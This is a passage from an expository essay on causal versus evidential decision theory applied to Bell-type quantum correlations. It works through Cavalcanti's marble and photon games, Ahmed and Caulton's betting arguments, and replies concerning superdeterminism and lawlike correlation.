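F = (red, red) + (red, green) + (green, red) − (green, green)

If F is above 2.8, Alice wins $1,000,000. Otherwise, she gets nothing. She can decline to play and take $1,000 instead. She has watched the show many times and knows that almost everyone who plays wins the million.

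For a high score, the marks should differ when both marbles are green and match otherwise. If they follow this pattern in a share s of cases for every combination, F is 8s − 4, so a score of 2.8 corresponds to s = 85%. A combination that never comes up counts as zero, so Alice can't win by pressing only red buttons, which would leave just two terms, each worth at most 1.

### Why marbles marked in advance should score at most 2

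Bob tells Alice that each box already contains both of its marbles, with the marks printed on them. Take one pair of boxes, and write r and g for the marks on Alice's red and green marbles and r′ and g′ for the marks on Bob's. If anyone could see all four marbles, the score for this pair would be

rr′ + rg′ + gr′ − gg′ = r(r′ + g′) + g(r′ − g′)

If Bob's two marks are the same, the second bracket is 0 and the first is +2 or −2. If they differ, the first is 0 and the second is +2 or −2, so the total is always +2 or −2. For example, if all four marks are +1, the total is 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2. An average of such totals can't be more than 2, which corresponds to a share s of 75%.

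But nobody ever sees all four marbles, since pressing one button destroys the marble of the other colour. Bob has to take the four averages from different groups of boxes, so, as with Mermin's instruction sets, the limit applies to his score only if every group contains the same mixture. According to Bob, the mixtures differ because the boxes come from a single source whose mechanism somehow matches the marks to the buttons Alice and Charlie will press, so that F comes out close to 2√2, or about 2.828.

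Alice asks what would happen if she looked inside a box to learn the prediction and then pressed the other button. Bob replies that opening a box destroys the marbles. Cavalcanti regards this rule as essential, because an agent who can read a prediction of her own choice can defy it. The rule also blocks the defence of EDT that Eells and others offer in Fred's case, because Alice can learn nothing about the marbles by reflecting on her motives. With real particles, the concealment would have a physical basis, because an experimenter who knew the hidden state could use it to send signals faster than light.

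(He applies the same reasoning to AI programs. A second copy of a program can predict what the first will do, so a program could face a real Newcomb problem, and a company choosing a decision theory for such programs would, in his view, clearly prefer EDT. A program that could inspect all the relevant parts of its own algorithm would already know the prediction, and would never be in a Newcomb problem at all.)

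### Alice's refusal

Alice believes Bob's explanation and follows CDT. She can decline to play or choose any of the 2ᴺ possible sequences of red and green, so she needs the causal probability of winning with each sequence.

The agent can't change the marks on the marbles. She knows they are correlated with the buttons she will press, but under CDT she can't use that correlation, so she averages over the possible marks, weighting them by her unconditional credences. The boxes all look alike to her, so she applies the same average to every pair. All four terms of F therefore come from a single mixture of marbles, and F's causal expectation is at most 2 for every sequence.

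The result is the same if each mark is random and not fixed until someone presses a button. Each of r, g, r′ and g′ is then an average between −1 and +1 instead of a definite mark, and the expression above still cannot exceed 2. She only needs to assume that no signal about her button can reach Bob's box in time, and that no signal about his button can reach hers.

Cavalcanti assumes that there are enough boxes to make luck irrelevant. About 90,000 pairs would be enough. If the pairs are independent and the long-run average of F is 2√2, the score then passes 2.8 in roughly 99.9% of games, so playing is worth about $999,000 under EDT. On Alice's causal probabilities, a score of 2.8 would be nearly 70 standard deviations above the highest value she can expect, so playing is worth practically nothing under CDT, and she takes the $1,000.

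The earlier winners don't change her mind. Each one makes her more confident that people who play go home rich, but Bob's story about the boxes already explains why they do, so she has no reason to give up that story. She is like someone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem after watching many one-boxers leave with a million.

In *Causal Decision Theory and EPR correlations*, Ahmed and Caulton object to the calculation. They argue that Charlie's button is not up to Alice, so she should treat it as part of the state of the world rather than as one of her acts.

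### A million closed boxes

A defender of CDT might object that the marble game is not much like Newcomb's problem. Cavalcanti doesn't claim that it is, and answers that CDT should apply to every decision problem. He also offers a version of Newcomb's problem that is more like the game.

There are a million closed boxes and an open one that holds $1,000. Alice must take exactly one closed box and may take the open box as well. If the predictor expected her to leave the open box, it put $1,000,000 in the closed box it expected her to pick. If it expected her to take the open box, it put the $1,000,000 in a closed box chosen at random. Suppose she takes only box 3679 and finds the million. Unless she believes in backward causation, she can't think that her choice put the money there, because the predictor put it there before she chose.

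If the agent is 90% confident that the predictor has foreseen her exact choice, a single closed box is worth about $900,000 under EDT. Under CDT, she averages over all the places where the money might be, so any one box has a one-in-a-million chance of containing it and is worth $1, and she takes the open box as well.

The value of $1 assumes that Alice has no idea which box she will pick. If she thought there was a 50% chance that she would take box 3679 and leave the open one, her unconditional credence that the money was in 3679 would be about 0.45, and under CDT the box would be worth about $450,000. Taking the open box would still add $1,000, so the value of box 3679 doesn't affect her choice in this version, but it does in the marble game, where she has to give up the $1,000 to play.

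### The Bell game

A source of entangled photons can replace the marble boxes. Each button then turns a polariser, a filter that sorts photons by the direction their light waves vibrate, and the two possible results count as +1 and −1. Bob's score becomes the quantity in an inequality that John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt published in 1969. This inequality contains four correlations, and most Bell experiments test it.

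*Tackling Loopholes in Experimental Tests of Bell's Inequality* (2020) gives the best settings as 0° and 45° on one side and 22.5° and 67.5° on the other. Let Alice's red button mean 45° and her green one 0°, and let Charlie's red mean 22.5° and his green 67.5°. Suppose the source is one whose photons always give the same result when the two polarisers are parallel. When the polarisers are at an angle θ to each other, quantum mechanics gives the product of the results an average of cos 2θ. On three of the combinations θ is 22.5° and the average is about 0.707. On (green, green) it is 67.5° and the average is about −0.707. Since the last term is subtracted,

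F = 4 × 0.707 ≈ 2.828, or exactly 2√2

No other quantum experiment could score higher. Boris Tsirelson proved this in 1980, and *The device-independent outlook on quantum physics* (2013) gives a short proof. The proof squares the operator that represents the combination F in quantum theory. The square equals 4 plus a term that is zero if the two measurements on either particle are compatible and at most 4 otherwise. The square is therefore at most 8, so F is at most √8, or 2√2.

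Laboratories can come very close to this limit. In *Approaching Tsirelson's bound in a photon pair experiment*, Poh, Joshi and colleagues (2015) measured a score of 2.82759 ± 0.00051 from about 33 million photon pairs, comfortably above Bob's line of 2.8. Their procedure differed somewhat from his game. They left the polarisers in each position for a minute at a time, and their detectors caught only about 40% of the photons that arrived, so they had to assume that the pairs they registered were a fair sample. Bob could use equipment like theirs if he turned the polarisers for every pair and Alice agreed to leave unregistered pairs out of the score.

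### From a firm belief to a small credence

Alice refused because she believed Bob's story about the boxes. The corresponding story about photons is superdeterminism, which hardly anyone believes. An agent sure of nonlocal causation or retrocausality would have causal probabilities equal to the quantum ones, so would gladly play. But Cavalcanti argues that an agent who is unsure should refuse some versions of the game.

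He treats each K as having two parts. One specifies the general causal hypothesis, such as superdeterminism or nonlocal causation, and the other fills in the details. He then sorts the general hypotheses into two groups. Let ε be the agent's total credence in those that limit F to 2, which are superdeterminism and, as he believes, acausal correlation. The remaining 1 − ε goes to hypotheses that agree with quantum mechanics and allow F to reach 2√2. Averaged over both groups, the causal expectation of F is at most

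2ε + 2√2(1 − ε) = 2√2 − (2√2 − 2)ε ≈ 2.828 − 0.828ε

This is below 2√2 whenever ε is above zero, so Bob can move the winning threshold above the agent's causal expectation but below the score that the photons will actually produce.

| ε | Highest causal expectation of F | Gap below 2√2 | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.414 | 0.414 | about 1,700 |
| 0.1 | 2.746 | 0.083 | about 42,000 |
| 0.01 | 2.820 | 0.008 | about 4.2 million |

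The last column assumes that Bob puts the line in the middle of the gap and wants the quantum score to exceed it by three standard deviations. Every time ε falls by a factor of 10, he needs 100 times as many pairs. If the agent's credence is one in a million, Bob needs about 420 trillion pairs, which would take some 120,000 years to record at the rate Poh and colleagues achieved. Cavalcanti claims only that enough pairs are available in principle.

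The gap remains even if the source is imperfect. If the apparatus produces an average score of q instead of 2√2, and the agent knows this, her causal expectation is at most 2ε + q(1 − ε), which is still below q if q is greater than 2. But to find a small gap, Bob would need to know q very accurately and have some idea of ε.

Cavalcanti concludes that the agent will refuse to play whenever the line is in the gap, even though her prize depends on whether F passes the line, not on F's average. The agent needs some credence in superdeterminism or in acausal correlation, and he thinks she has a positive reason for it that doesn't rely on regularity. He argues that relativity is the best available theory of causal structure, that Bell took it to imply local causality, and that both hypotheses explain the quantum results without faster-than-light causation. He thinks this distinguishes them from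 the idea that a cup of tea might destroy the universe, a comparison suggested by a referee.

### The argument in five steps

Cavalcanti summarises his case as follows:

1. An agent who follows CDT needs an account of which events her act can influence.
2. Once she has one, her causal probabilities take the form of a local hidden-variable model.
3. She should give some credence to each of the causal hypotheses that could explain the quantum correlations.
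4. On some of them, her causal probabilities differ from the quantum ones, and Bell's theorem shows how to build a game that exploits the difference.
5. Every observation is compatible with all the hypotheses, so watching the correlations again and again cannot change her initial credences, and by CDT she should always choose the losing strategy.

The second step is too general as stated, because the agent's causal probabilities have the restricted form only on the hypotheses that the fourth step picks out. The third step is therefore necessary, since without some credence in those hypotheses, her causal expectation would not fall below the quantum value.

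### An agent who is sure of local causality

In a footnote, Cavalcanti adds a second criticism, which does not involve small credences. It concerns an agent who firmly believes that causes work locally and forwards in time, perhaps because she has never heard of Bell's theorem. Someone tells her a story like Bob's. The only explanation she can accept for the high scores is a common cause of the marks and the buttons, and this explains them perfectly well. Further high scores therefore give her no reason to revise her causal beliefs, so she keeps making the same bets however much they cost her.

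He admits that there may be no such agent. If there were, she could say afterwards that someone had cheated her and that her decision theory was not to blame, and he doesn't dispute this. But he thinks defenders of CDT must still explain why a record of quantum correlations should change anyone's view of what causes what, when they say that no record of rich one-boxers should do so in Newcomb's problem. They could answer that physicists had to give up local causality because it cannot account for the correlations. He replies that it can if statistical independence fails, and that relativity counts in favour of local causality.

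Joseph Berkovitz had already used quantum mechanics to construct a Newcomb-type problem in his Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Quantum nonlocality* (1995). Cavalcanti heard of the example only after he had prepared his own manuscript. He says that its set-up and analysis are quite different from his, but that it too concerns an agent who doesn't know Bell's theorem. Ahmed and Caulton consider the example no more realistic than one with a supernatural predictor, because Berkovitz's agent believes in instruction sets that are not correlated with her settings, and experiments have refuted that hypothesis. This objection doesn't apply to the Bell game, because an agent can know every experimental result to date and still have some credence in superdeterminism.

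### What the bets would reveal

Cavalcanti leaves defenders of CDT with two options. They can accept that CDT is wrong, which is the conclusion he favours, or they can repeat Lewis's reply to the one-boxers and say that in the Bell game, too, only the irrational get rich.

If they choose the second option, an agent's bets become evidence of what she thinks causes the correlations. Bob could keep offering her the game, raising the line each time, until she preferred the safe money. On Cavalcanti's analysis, she would stop playing when the line passed her causal expectation of F. If she played at every line up to 2.79 and refused above it, her choices would imply a credence of about 4.6% in the hypotheses that limit F to 2, since (2.828 − 2.79) / 0.828 ≈ 0.046.

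Cavalcanti finds it surprising that two physicists would bet differently on the same apparatus because of a metaphysical disagreement that no experiment could settle.

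## Does the game still work when the credence is very small?

Cavalcanti's argument about small credences depends on the agent's causal expectation of F. If ε is 0.01, this expectation is at most 2.820, while the actual value will be about 2.828. He concludes that she will refuse to play whenever Bob puts the line between these two numbers. But Bob pays her $1,000,000 if F is above the line and nothing otherwise, so her decision should depend on the causal probability that F will be above the line, rather than on her expectation of F. Cavalcanti doesn't work out this probability for an agent who is unsure of the causal hypothesis, but it is close to 1.

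### One doubt about every pair

Suppose that ε is 0.01, the line is at 2.824, and there are enough pairs of photons to make luck unimportant. If one of the hypotheses that limit F to 2 is true, the agent's causal probability of winning is practically zero. If they are all false, it is practically 1. Averaged over both possibilities,

causal probability of winning ≈ ε × 0 + (1 − ε) × 1 = 1 − ε = 0.99

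The game is therefore worth about $990,000 to her under CDT. The alternative is $1,000, so she plays. She would refuse only if 1,000,000 × (1 − ε) were less than 1,000, that is, if ε were above 0.999. Bob can put the line anywhere between 2 and 2.828 without changing this, as long as he uses enough pairs.

The figure of 2.820 is misleading because it averages two scores that are far apart, and the agent thinks a score near 2.820 is very unlikely. A traveller might be 99% confident that a train will take 60 minutes and 1% confident that it will take 160. Her expected journey time is 61 minutes, but she can still be 99% confident of arriving within 60 and a half.

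Cavalcanti's conclusion would follow if each pair of photons had a separate 1% chance of obeying superdeterminism. About one pair in a hundred would then lower the score, and over a long series F would settle near 2.820. His formula for an unsure agent gives the right causal probabilities for a single pair, whether the chance is separate for each pair or common to all of them. The difference matters a great deal for the average of many pairs. The agent is unsure how entangled particles work in general, so whichever hypothesis is true is true of every pair.

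Cavalcanti assumes there are enough boxes to rule out luck. In that case, if Alice is certain of Bob's story, she should expect a score close to her causal expectation. If she is unsure, she should expect a score far from the average across the hypotheses, and adding more boxes won't change that.

### A larger safe payment

Bob can still exploit her by raising the payment for declining to, say, $995,000. On her evidential probabilities the game is worth almost $1,000,000, so she ought to play. Under CDT it is worth only about $990,000, so she takes the safe payment and gives up about $5,000.

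For other values of ε, the safe payment must be between $1,000,000 × (1 − ε) and $1,000,000. The most she can lose is therefore ε times the prize, which is $10,000 if ε is 0.01 and $1 if ε is one in a million.

This version also needs far fewer pairs, because Bob no longer has to fit the line into a narrow gap. He can put it at 2.4, roughly halfway between 2 and 2.828. With 1,700 pairs, the expected quantum score is about six standard deviations above the line, and a score of 2 is nearly five below it. That many pairs is enough even for a credence of one in a million, for which the original plan needed 420 trillion.

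It also changes how Bob could find out what she believes. Given enough pairs, an agent with a small ε plays at any line below 2.828, so Bob can't learn her credence by varying the line. Cavalcanti had expected agents with different credences to stop playing at different lines. Bob should vary the safe payment instead. If she plays when it is $985,000 and declines when it is $995,000, her credence in the hypotheses that limit F to 2 is between 0.5% and 1.5%.

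### Charlie's button

Ahmed and Caulton point out a second problem with the marble game. Charlie's button is part of the state of the world, not one of Alice's acts, but Cavalcanti's formula treats it exactly like Alice's button. Ahmed and Caulton conclude that Cavalcanti's reasoning is invalid.

CDT doesn't tell Alice to ignore a correlation between two things that are both beyond her influence, such as Charlie's button and the marks on the marbles. She should therefore use one mixture of marbles for the boxes on which he presses red and another for the boxes on which he presses green. With r and g for the marks on her marbles and r′ and g′ for the marks on Bob's, as before, her causal expectation of F has two parts:

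average of (rr′ + gr′) when Charlie presses red + average of (rg′ − gg′) when Charlie presses green

Neither part can exceed 2, but the proof that the *total* can't exceed 2 works only if both parts come from the same mixture, which is no longer guaranteed.

Suppose, for example, that the mechanism correctly predicts Charlie's choices and that its marks do not depend on Alice's. When he is going to press red, it gives r, g and r′ the same mark. When he is going to press green, it gives r and g′ the same mark and g the opposite one. Each part is then 2, and F is 4. If the mechanism produced the right match or mismatch for each combination only about 85% of the time, F would be about 2.83 whichever buttons Alice pressed. Alice could believe all of this, follow CDT and be willing to play.

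The objection doesn't protect her under every version of superdeterminism. If the mechanism predicts her choices but not Charlie's, the mixture is the same whichever button he presses, and the limit of 2 applies again. So for the game with Charlie, ε should include only the versions of superdeterminism on which her causal expectation of F is at most 2. This makes ε smaller, but she would need a further reason to make it zero.

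A simpler remedy is to remove Charlie from the game and let Alice choose both settings for every pair. Both choices are then her acts, so CDT makes her ignore any correlation between either setting and the marbles, and all four terms of F come from a single mixture again.

When two people choose at the same moment on opposite sides of the globe, no ordinary signal can carry one detector's setting to the other. Having one person choose both settings in advance weakens this safeguard, because a signal then has time to do so. An agent might suspect that some hidden signal does this, but then her choice would influence the results, and her causal probabilities on that hypothesis would agree with the quantum ones. Any credence she gives to it is therefore part of the 1 − ε and doesn't affect the argument.

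### Betting on the same reading

Ahmed and Caulton's own bets need only one agent, who sets both switches on Mermin's device. Schwarz describes a version from Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014). The agent first chooses two different settings (1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3). She then bets either that the two readings will match, which pays $2 if she is right, or that they will differ, which pays $1.

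Readings on different settings agree a quarter of the time. Under EDT, a bet on the same reading is therefore worth 2 × 1/4 = $0.50 and a bet on different readings is worth 1 × 3/4 = $0.75, whichever settings she chooses. She should bet on different readings.

Now suppose that she follows CDT and is certain that the particles carry instruction sets correlated with her settings but not caused by them. Let a be the causal probability of agreement on a given pair of settings. The bet on the same reading is worth 2a and the bet on different readings is worth 1 − a. As the proof about instruction sets requires, the three values of a add up to at least 1. Call the largest M and the smallest m. The one in between can't be larger than M, so

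M + M + m ≥ 1, and therefore 2M ≥ 1 − m

The left-hand side is the value of her best bet on the same reading, and the right-hand side is the value of her best bet on different readings. So her best bet on the same reading is at least as good for her as any bet on different readings.

If all three values of a are exactly 1/3, every bet is worth about 67 cents under CDT and she may choose any of them. Adding a cent to the $2 prize breaks the tie. She will then bet on the same reading every time and collect about 50 cents a run, when she could have collected 75 cents.

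Ahmed and Caulton think that taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is essentially the same mistake. They accept that EDT recommends taking one box, and they defend that choice on the same statistical grounds as the bet on different readings.

### When there are no instruction sets

The argument so far covers A2, the hypothesis of correlated instruction sets. On B2 and C2, where the correlation has no cause, there may be no list to guarantee that readings agree on equal settings. Cavalcanti believed acausal correlation would lead CDT into the same trouble. Ahmed and Caulton think he was right, but they say his one-sentence argument depends on his mistake about Charlie's button. They invented a second family of bets for B2 and C2.

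In these bets, both switches are on the same setting. The agent can decline, or she can pay z dollars, where z is between 0 and 1, for a ticket that pays $1 if the readings agree. As Koberinski and colleagues explain, she gains 1 − z dollars if they agree and loses z dollars if they don't. In practice they always agree, so under EDT she should buy at any price below $1. Under CDT the ticket is worth x − z, where x is the causal probability of agreement. If x is less than 1, she turns down a sure profit at any price between x and 1.

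She can avoid this by holding that x is 1 on every setting, and Ahmed and Caulton concede that she may. They then argue that she is open to the bets on *different* settings. On B2, neither reading causes the other, so they take the two readings to be independent in chance as well. Independent readings can be certain to agree only if each has a chance of 0 or 1. The chances for the three settings then work like an instruction set, and the three values of a must again add up to at least 1. They suggest letting her choose her bet after the run but before she sees the result, so that her choice has no effect on the readings.

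The doubtful step is from causal independence to independence in chance. Someone who accepts B2 believes the readings are correlated without a cause, and might say the chances should reflect that correlation. An agent who is certain of instruction sets cannot reply this way, because the lists give her the causal probabilities.

### From certainty to a small credence

In *Causal Decision Theory and EPR correlations*, Ahmed and Caulton extend their argument to any credence above zero, but payoffs of $2 and $1 don't work when the credence is very small. With ε at 0.01, the causal probability of agreement on any pair is at most 0.99/4 + 0.01 = 0.2575, even if the agent thinks the lists are certain to match on that pair. Under CDT, a bet on the same reading is then worth at most 51.5 cents and a bet on different readings at least 74 cents, so she bets correctly.

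To exploit a small credence, the seller has to make the two bets almost equally good. By the quantum probabilities, a bet that pays $3 for the same reading and a bet that pays $1 for different readings are both worth 75 cents. If the seller lowers the $3 prize to $2.99, the bet on the same reading is worth only 74.75 cents. Suppose ε is 0.01 and the lists match on each pair a third of the time. The causal probability of agreement is then about 0.2508. By CDT, the bet on the same reading is worth just under 75 cents and the bet on different readings about 74.9, so she bets on the same reading and loses a quarter of a cent per run on average compared with the other bet.

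The tickets on equal settings can be adjusted in the same way. If an agent gives 1% credence to a version of B2 on which the readings are, causally speaking, two independent coin tosses, her causal probability of agreement is 0.99 + 0.01/2 = 0.995. If someone offers her the $1 ticket for $0.997, she declines, and so gives up three tenths of a cent that she is certain to win.

### The $1,200 ticket

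We can reduce all of this to a single ticket, with figures chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. The agent picks any two different settings on Mermin's device and sets both switches herself. The ticket pays $1,200 if the readings agree.

Every hypothesis that fits the data gives the readings an evidential probability of 1/4 of agreeing, so the ticket's long-run value is $300. Let ε be her credence in correlated instruction sets that her choice doesn't cause. The rest of her credence goes to hypotheses on which the causal probability of agreement is also 1/4. Under the instruction sets, at least one pair of settings has a causal probability of agreement of 1/3 or more. By CDT, the ticket for that pair is therefore worth at least

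1,200 × [(1 − ε)/4 + ε/3] = 300 + 100ε

If ε is 0.01, this is $301. If a seller charges $300.50, the agent's expected profit under CDT is at least 50 cents, so she buys, but on average she loses 50 cents.

She is exploitable in the strict sense, because she knows from her own evidential probabilities that she will lose this money on average. Her losses don't lower ε, so she buys the next ticket.

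The most that the seller can count on taking from her is the difference between the two probabilities of agreement. For each dollar of prize this is

(1 − ε)/4 + ε/3 − 1/4 = ε/12

With a prize of $1,200 and ε at 0.01, the limit is $1 a run, and the seller has to charge slightly less to give her a reason to buy. That limit holds if the instruction sets contribute only their guaranteed minimum of ε/3. If she thinks that lists such as YYY are common, the causal probability of agreement is higher and she will pay more, but a seller who doesn't know which lists she thinks are common can't rely on that.

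### How many runs it takes

An average loss of 50 cents a run is hard to notice when each run either wins her $899.50 or costs her $300.50. The standard deviation of a single result is $1,200 × √(3/16), or about $520. Over 100 runs her expected loss is $50, but the standard deviation of her total is about $5,200, so she could easily be ahead.

Over n runs the average loss grows in proportion to n, but the standard deviation grows only in proportion to √n. For the average loss to be three standard deviations away from breaking even, n must satisfy

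0.50 × n = 3 × 520 × √n

which gives about 9.7 million runs. By then she has lost about $4.9 million on average, and the chance that she is still ahead is little more than one in a thousand. At the rate at which Poh and colleagues recorded photon pairs, this would take about a day.

If the seller always sets the price halfway between $300 and the ticket's least value under CDT, the average loss is proportional to ε. The number of runs is then proportional to 1/ε²:

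| ε | Price of the ticket | Average loss per run | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $305 | $5 | about 97,000 |
| 0.01 | $300.50 | 50 cents | about 9.7 million |
| 0.001 | $300.05 | 5 cents | about 970 million |
| One in a million | $300.00005 | 0.005 cents | about 970 trillion |

The last row would take nearly 280,000 years. Raising the stakes doesn't shorten that time. If the seller multiplies the prize and the price by 1,000, the average loss and the standard deviation both become 1,000 times as large, so the agent is exactly as likely as before to be ahead after a given number of runs.

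### A ticket on a thousand runs

The ticket needs so many runs because most of what it pays depends on luck. Cavalcanti's idea of giving a prize for a total score can remove nearly all that luck, and the calculation is short with Mermin's three settings.

Let the agent pick one pair of different settings and keep it for 1,000 runs. She receives $1,200 if the readings agree in at least a third of the runs, which means 334 or more. Quantum mechanics predicts about 250 agreements and gives 334 or more a probability of less than two in a billion.

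Now suppose that the particles carry instruction sets. Each list has matching entries on at least one pair of settings. A thousand lists therefore supply at least 1,000 matches across the three pairs, and at least one pair must get 334 or more. It follows that the causal probabilities of winning on the three pairs add up to at least 1, and the best of them is at least 1/3. With ε at 0.01, the best ticket is worth at least

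1,200 × 0.01 × 1/3 = $4

under CDT. A seller who charges $2 keeps the $2 practically every time.

Larger stakes help the seller here. If the agent's credence is one in a million, a prize of $12,000,000 makes the ticket worth at least $4 to her again, though its value on the evidential probabilities is about two cents. A very small credence is therefore not enough to keep her losses hidden for thousands of years, but the seller has to offer an enormous prize to make the loss worth collecting.

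### Could she change her mind while deciding?

An agent's causal probabilities depend partly on what she expects to choose. If she thinks the particles' lists are correlated with her settings, the more confident she is that she will pick 1 and 2, the more confident she should be that the lists are the kind that go with those settings. She might hope this will correct her causal probabilities before she buys.

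The goblins with their biased switches show what happens. When the agent is going to pick 1 and 2, the entries for 1 and 2 match on a quarter of the lists. When she is going to pick another pair, they match on three eighths. Let q be her credence that she will pick 1 and 2. On this hypothesis, the causal probability of agreement on those settings is

q × 1/4 + (1 − q) × 3/8 = 3/8 − q/8

If she has no idea which pair she will pick, q is 1/3 and the result is 1/3. As q approaches 1, the result falls to the quantum figure of 1/4, and she no longer wants the ticket for 1 and 2 at $300.50. But the causal probability of agreement on each of the other pairs rises to 3/8, so a ticket for 1 and 3 or for 2 and 3 is worth $301.50 to her. As she becomes more likely to pick one of those, its value to her falls in the same way. Her deliberation settles only when she is equally likely to pick any of the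 three pairs. Each ticket is then worth $301 to her, so she still buys one at $300.50.

This does not depend on the goblins' particular numbers. The three causal probabilities add up to at least 1 whatever she believes about her own choice, so at every stage of her deliberation some pair has a causal probability of at least 1/3 under the hypothesis. This holds even if she is inclined not to buy at all, and it also holds for the ticket on 1,000 runs.

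The marble game is more vulnerable to this kind of reflection, even after both repairs. Suppose that Alice chooses all the buttons on both sides, her ε is 0.01 and she can take $995,000 instead of playing. If she becomes confident that she will press one particular sequence, she should also become confident that the marbles suit that sequence. She then no longer regards all the boxes as alike, and the limit of 2 no longer holds for that sequence. If her credence that she will play it is q, her causal probability of winning with it is at least about 0.99 + 0.01q. Once q is above one half, the game is worth more than $995,000 to her and she plays. Offering the safe payment therefore exploits her only if she has no such sequence in mind.

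She could also roll a die to pick the settings for her ticket. The result of the roll is not her act, so CDT lets her take account of its correlation with the lists, just as it does with Charlie's button. A ticket with settings picked by the die is worth exactly $300 to her, which is less than the price. So if she has to choose between the die and her own judgement, she will pick the settings herself and pay $300.50 to do it.

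## Must the agent disregard correlations that are not causal?

The agent who pays $300.50 for the $1,200 ticket knows that readings on different settings agree only a quarter of the time. She overpays because, under CDT, she ignores part of this knowledge when she weighs the unlikely hypothesis. A defender of CDT can ask why she has to ignore it. Two-boxers ignore the correlation between their choice and the predictor's forecast, but it doesn't follow that they must ignore every correlation that isn't causal.

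### Chances that measure causal influence

In *Causal Decision Theory and EPR correlations*, Ahmed and Caulton work with a version of CDT whose dependency hypotheses specify the chance of each outcome given each act. They hold that these chances should measure causal influence, so that the chance of Y given X exceeds the chance of Y alone only as far as X helps to bring Y about. This is their reason for treating causally unconnected readings, as on B2, as independent in chance:

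chance that both detectors read yes = chance that the left one does × chance that the right one does

They also assume that the far setting makes no difference to the chance of a reading. Together, these two assumptions imply Bell's limits, which the observed frequencies violate. Ahmed and Caulton answer in a footnote that the chances they mean are for single runs and may vary from one run to the next, so they need not match long-run frequencies. They compare this to Newcomb's problem, where choices and forecasts match over a long series, but the agent's choice on any one occasion makes no difference to the chance that the closed box is full.

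Suppose, for example, that the chance of agreement on settings 1 and 2 is 1 on a third of all runs and 0 on the rest. If the runs on which the experimenter chose 1 and 2 were a fair sample, the readings would agree on a third of them. They agree on only a quarter, so this answer requires a chance of 1 to be rarer when she chooses those settings than when she doesn't.

Koberinski and colleagues therefore think the footnote fails. Bell's proof already allows the chances to vary from run to run, and a deterministic theory, where every chance is 0 or 1, is the extreme case. The proof assumes only that the settings are independent of this variation. If the chances on every run obey Bell's limits, so does any average of them.

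This seems right about B2. Variation accounts for the frequencies only if statistical independence also fails, so someone who accepts B2 would have to add a second uncaused correlation, between the settings and the chances. Her view would then be very close to A2, which was supposed to be a different hypothesis.

### Correlations that hold by law

Koberinski and colleagues also reject the idea that CDT is about causation in any deep sense. They point out that Gibbard and Harper did not call their theory "causal decision theory" and that the name came from Lewis. In their view, what matters to an agent is how outcomes depend on her acts under the laws of nature. A causal connection is usually the best sign of such a dependence, but quantum mechanics may contain lawlike dependencies that are not causal. Her credence that an outcome would result from an act should equal her estimate of the outcome's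 chance given that act. She can take this chance from quantum theory or from experimental records, which both give 1/4 for readings on different settings.

They add that the assumptions about chance contradict the hypotheses they are supposed to apply to. Outcome independence, which is the multiplication rule above, is false under B2. Parameter independence, which is the assumption about the far setting, is false under C2. Someone who accepted B2 would therefore reject the rule, whatever decision theory they held.

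They also argue that an agent who accepted the assumptions and followed EDT would bet against the evidence too. This is true if she also accepts statistical independence, because her evidential probabilities then stay within Bell's limits. But if she thinks the chances are correlated with her settings, her evidential probabilities can still be the quantum ones, and she then bets correctly under EDT.

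A defender of CDT who counts lawlike correlations must still exclude some others, or CDT and EDT would never disagree. Koberinski and colleagues give an example of a correlation that does not count. A personality tester has put $1,000 in a closed box if a test taken two days ago indicated that the agent would leave an open box containing $50. The tester's record supports a credence of 0.6 that the prediction is correct. Under EDT, the closed box alone is worth 0.6 × 1,000 = $600 and both boxes are worth 0.4 × 1,050 + 0.6 × 50 = $450. Koberinski and colleagues would still take both boxes, because leaving the $50 would give the agent no reason to think she had raised her chance of getting the $1,000.

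### A bet on a finished run

Schwarz doubts that any coherent notion of chance measures causal influence. Suppose someone sets both switches to 3, runs the experiment and, without telling the agent the result, offers her a ticket for $0.90 that pays $1 if the readings agree. Buying the ticket can't influence the readings. If the chance of agreement is therefore one half whether or not she buys, it is one half overall. But the run is over and the detectors show the same reading, as they had to with both switches on 3. Schwarz asks in what sense the chance of agreement could still be one half.

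He suggests that defenders of CDT who want their K's to describe causal dependence should use conditionals about chances, such as "if she set the switches to 1 and 2, the chance of agreement would be 1/4". On theories in which measurement collapses the quantum state, nothing determines the readings beforehand, but the laws still guarantee that they agree on equal settings and give agreement a chance of 1/4 on different ones. These conditionals can be true even if neither reading causes the other. An agent who uses them buys the ticket for equal settings at any price below $1, and bets that the readings will differ when the settings are different.

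Together, these criticisms seriously weaken Ahmed and Caulton's case about B2 and C2. An agent who accepts that entangled readings are correlated by law, without a cause, has good reason to treat the quantum probabilities as her causal probabilities. Cavalcanti counted acausal correlation among the hypotheses that limit F to 2, so his ε is smaller if she reasons this way.

### Why superdeterminism is different

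On A2, the particles already carry their lists when the agent chooses. If she set the switches to 1 and 2, the readings would agree if the list is YYN and differ if it is YNY. The truth of Schwarz's conditionals therefore depends on the list, and under CDT she weights the lists by her unconditional credences. With the goblins' six lists, this gives agreement a causal probability of 1/3. So his version of CDT avoids the trouble with collapse theories, but here it gives the figure that makes the agent exploitable.

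She also can't say, as Koberinski and colleagues do of Bell experiments in general, that her acts are no evidence about the outcomes. On A2, choosing 1 and 2 is evidence that the entries for 1 and 2 differ. Like someone in front of the closed box, she faces a state of affairs that is already settled and correlated with her choice. If she takes both boxes because she can't change the contents, she seems bound to ignore the lists' correlation with her settings for the same reason.

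However, she ignores the correlation only while she can still choose the settings. Once she has set the switches to 1 and 2, her choice is a fact about the past, and she updates on it like any other fact. Her credence in agreement is then 1/4 on every hypothesis, and she bets correctly on the finished run, as Schwarz would expect. A seller must therefore sell her the ticket before she sets the switches. With ε at 0.01, she values the ticket at $301 before she sets them and at $300 a moment after, although she has seen no reading in between.

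She might reply that on A2, too, the correlation holds by law. That depends on the kind of superdeterminism. If the laws themselves restrict which lists can occur with which settings, then by Koberinski and colleagues' standard she may use the correlation, and the causal probability of agreement is 1/4. But suppose a law of nature also prevented an agent from taking just one box when that box was empty. By the same standard, the contents would depend on her choice, and she should take one box. If the correlation comes instead from a special arrangement of the early universe, it is reliable but does not hold by law, like the personality tester's record. She must then ignore it and can be exploited.

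### Six readings and the Kochen-Specker theorem

On A2, Koberinski and colleagues rely on the Bell-Kochen-Specker theorem, which they think puts the fault in the instruction sets and not in CDT.

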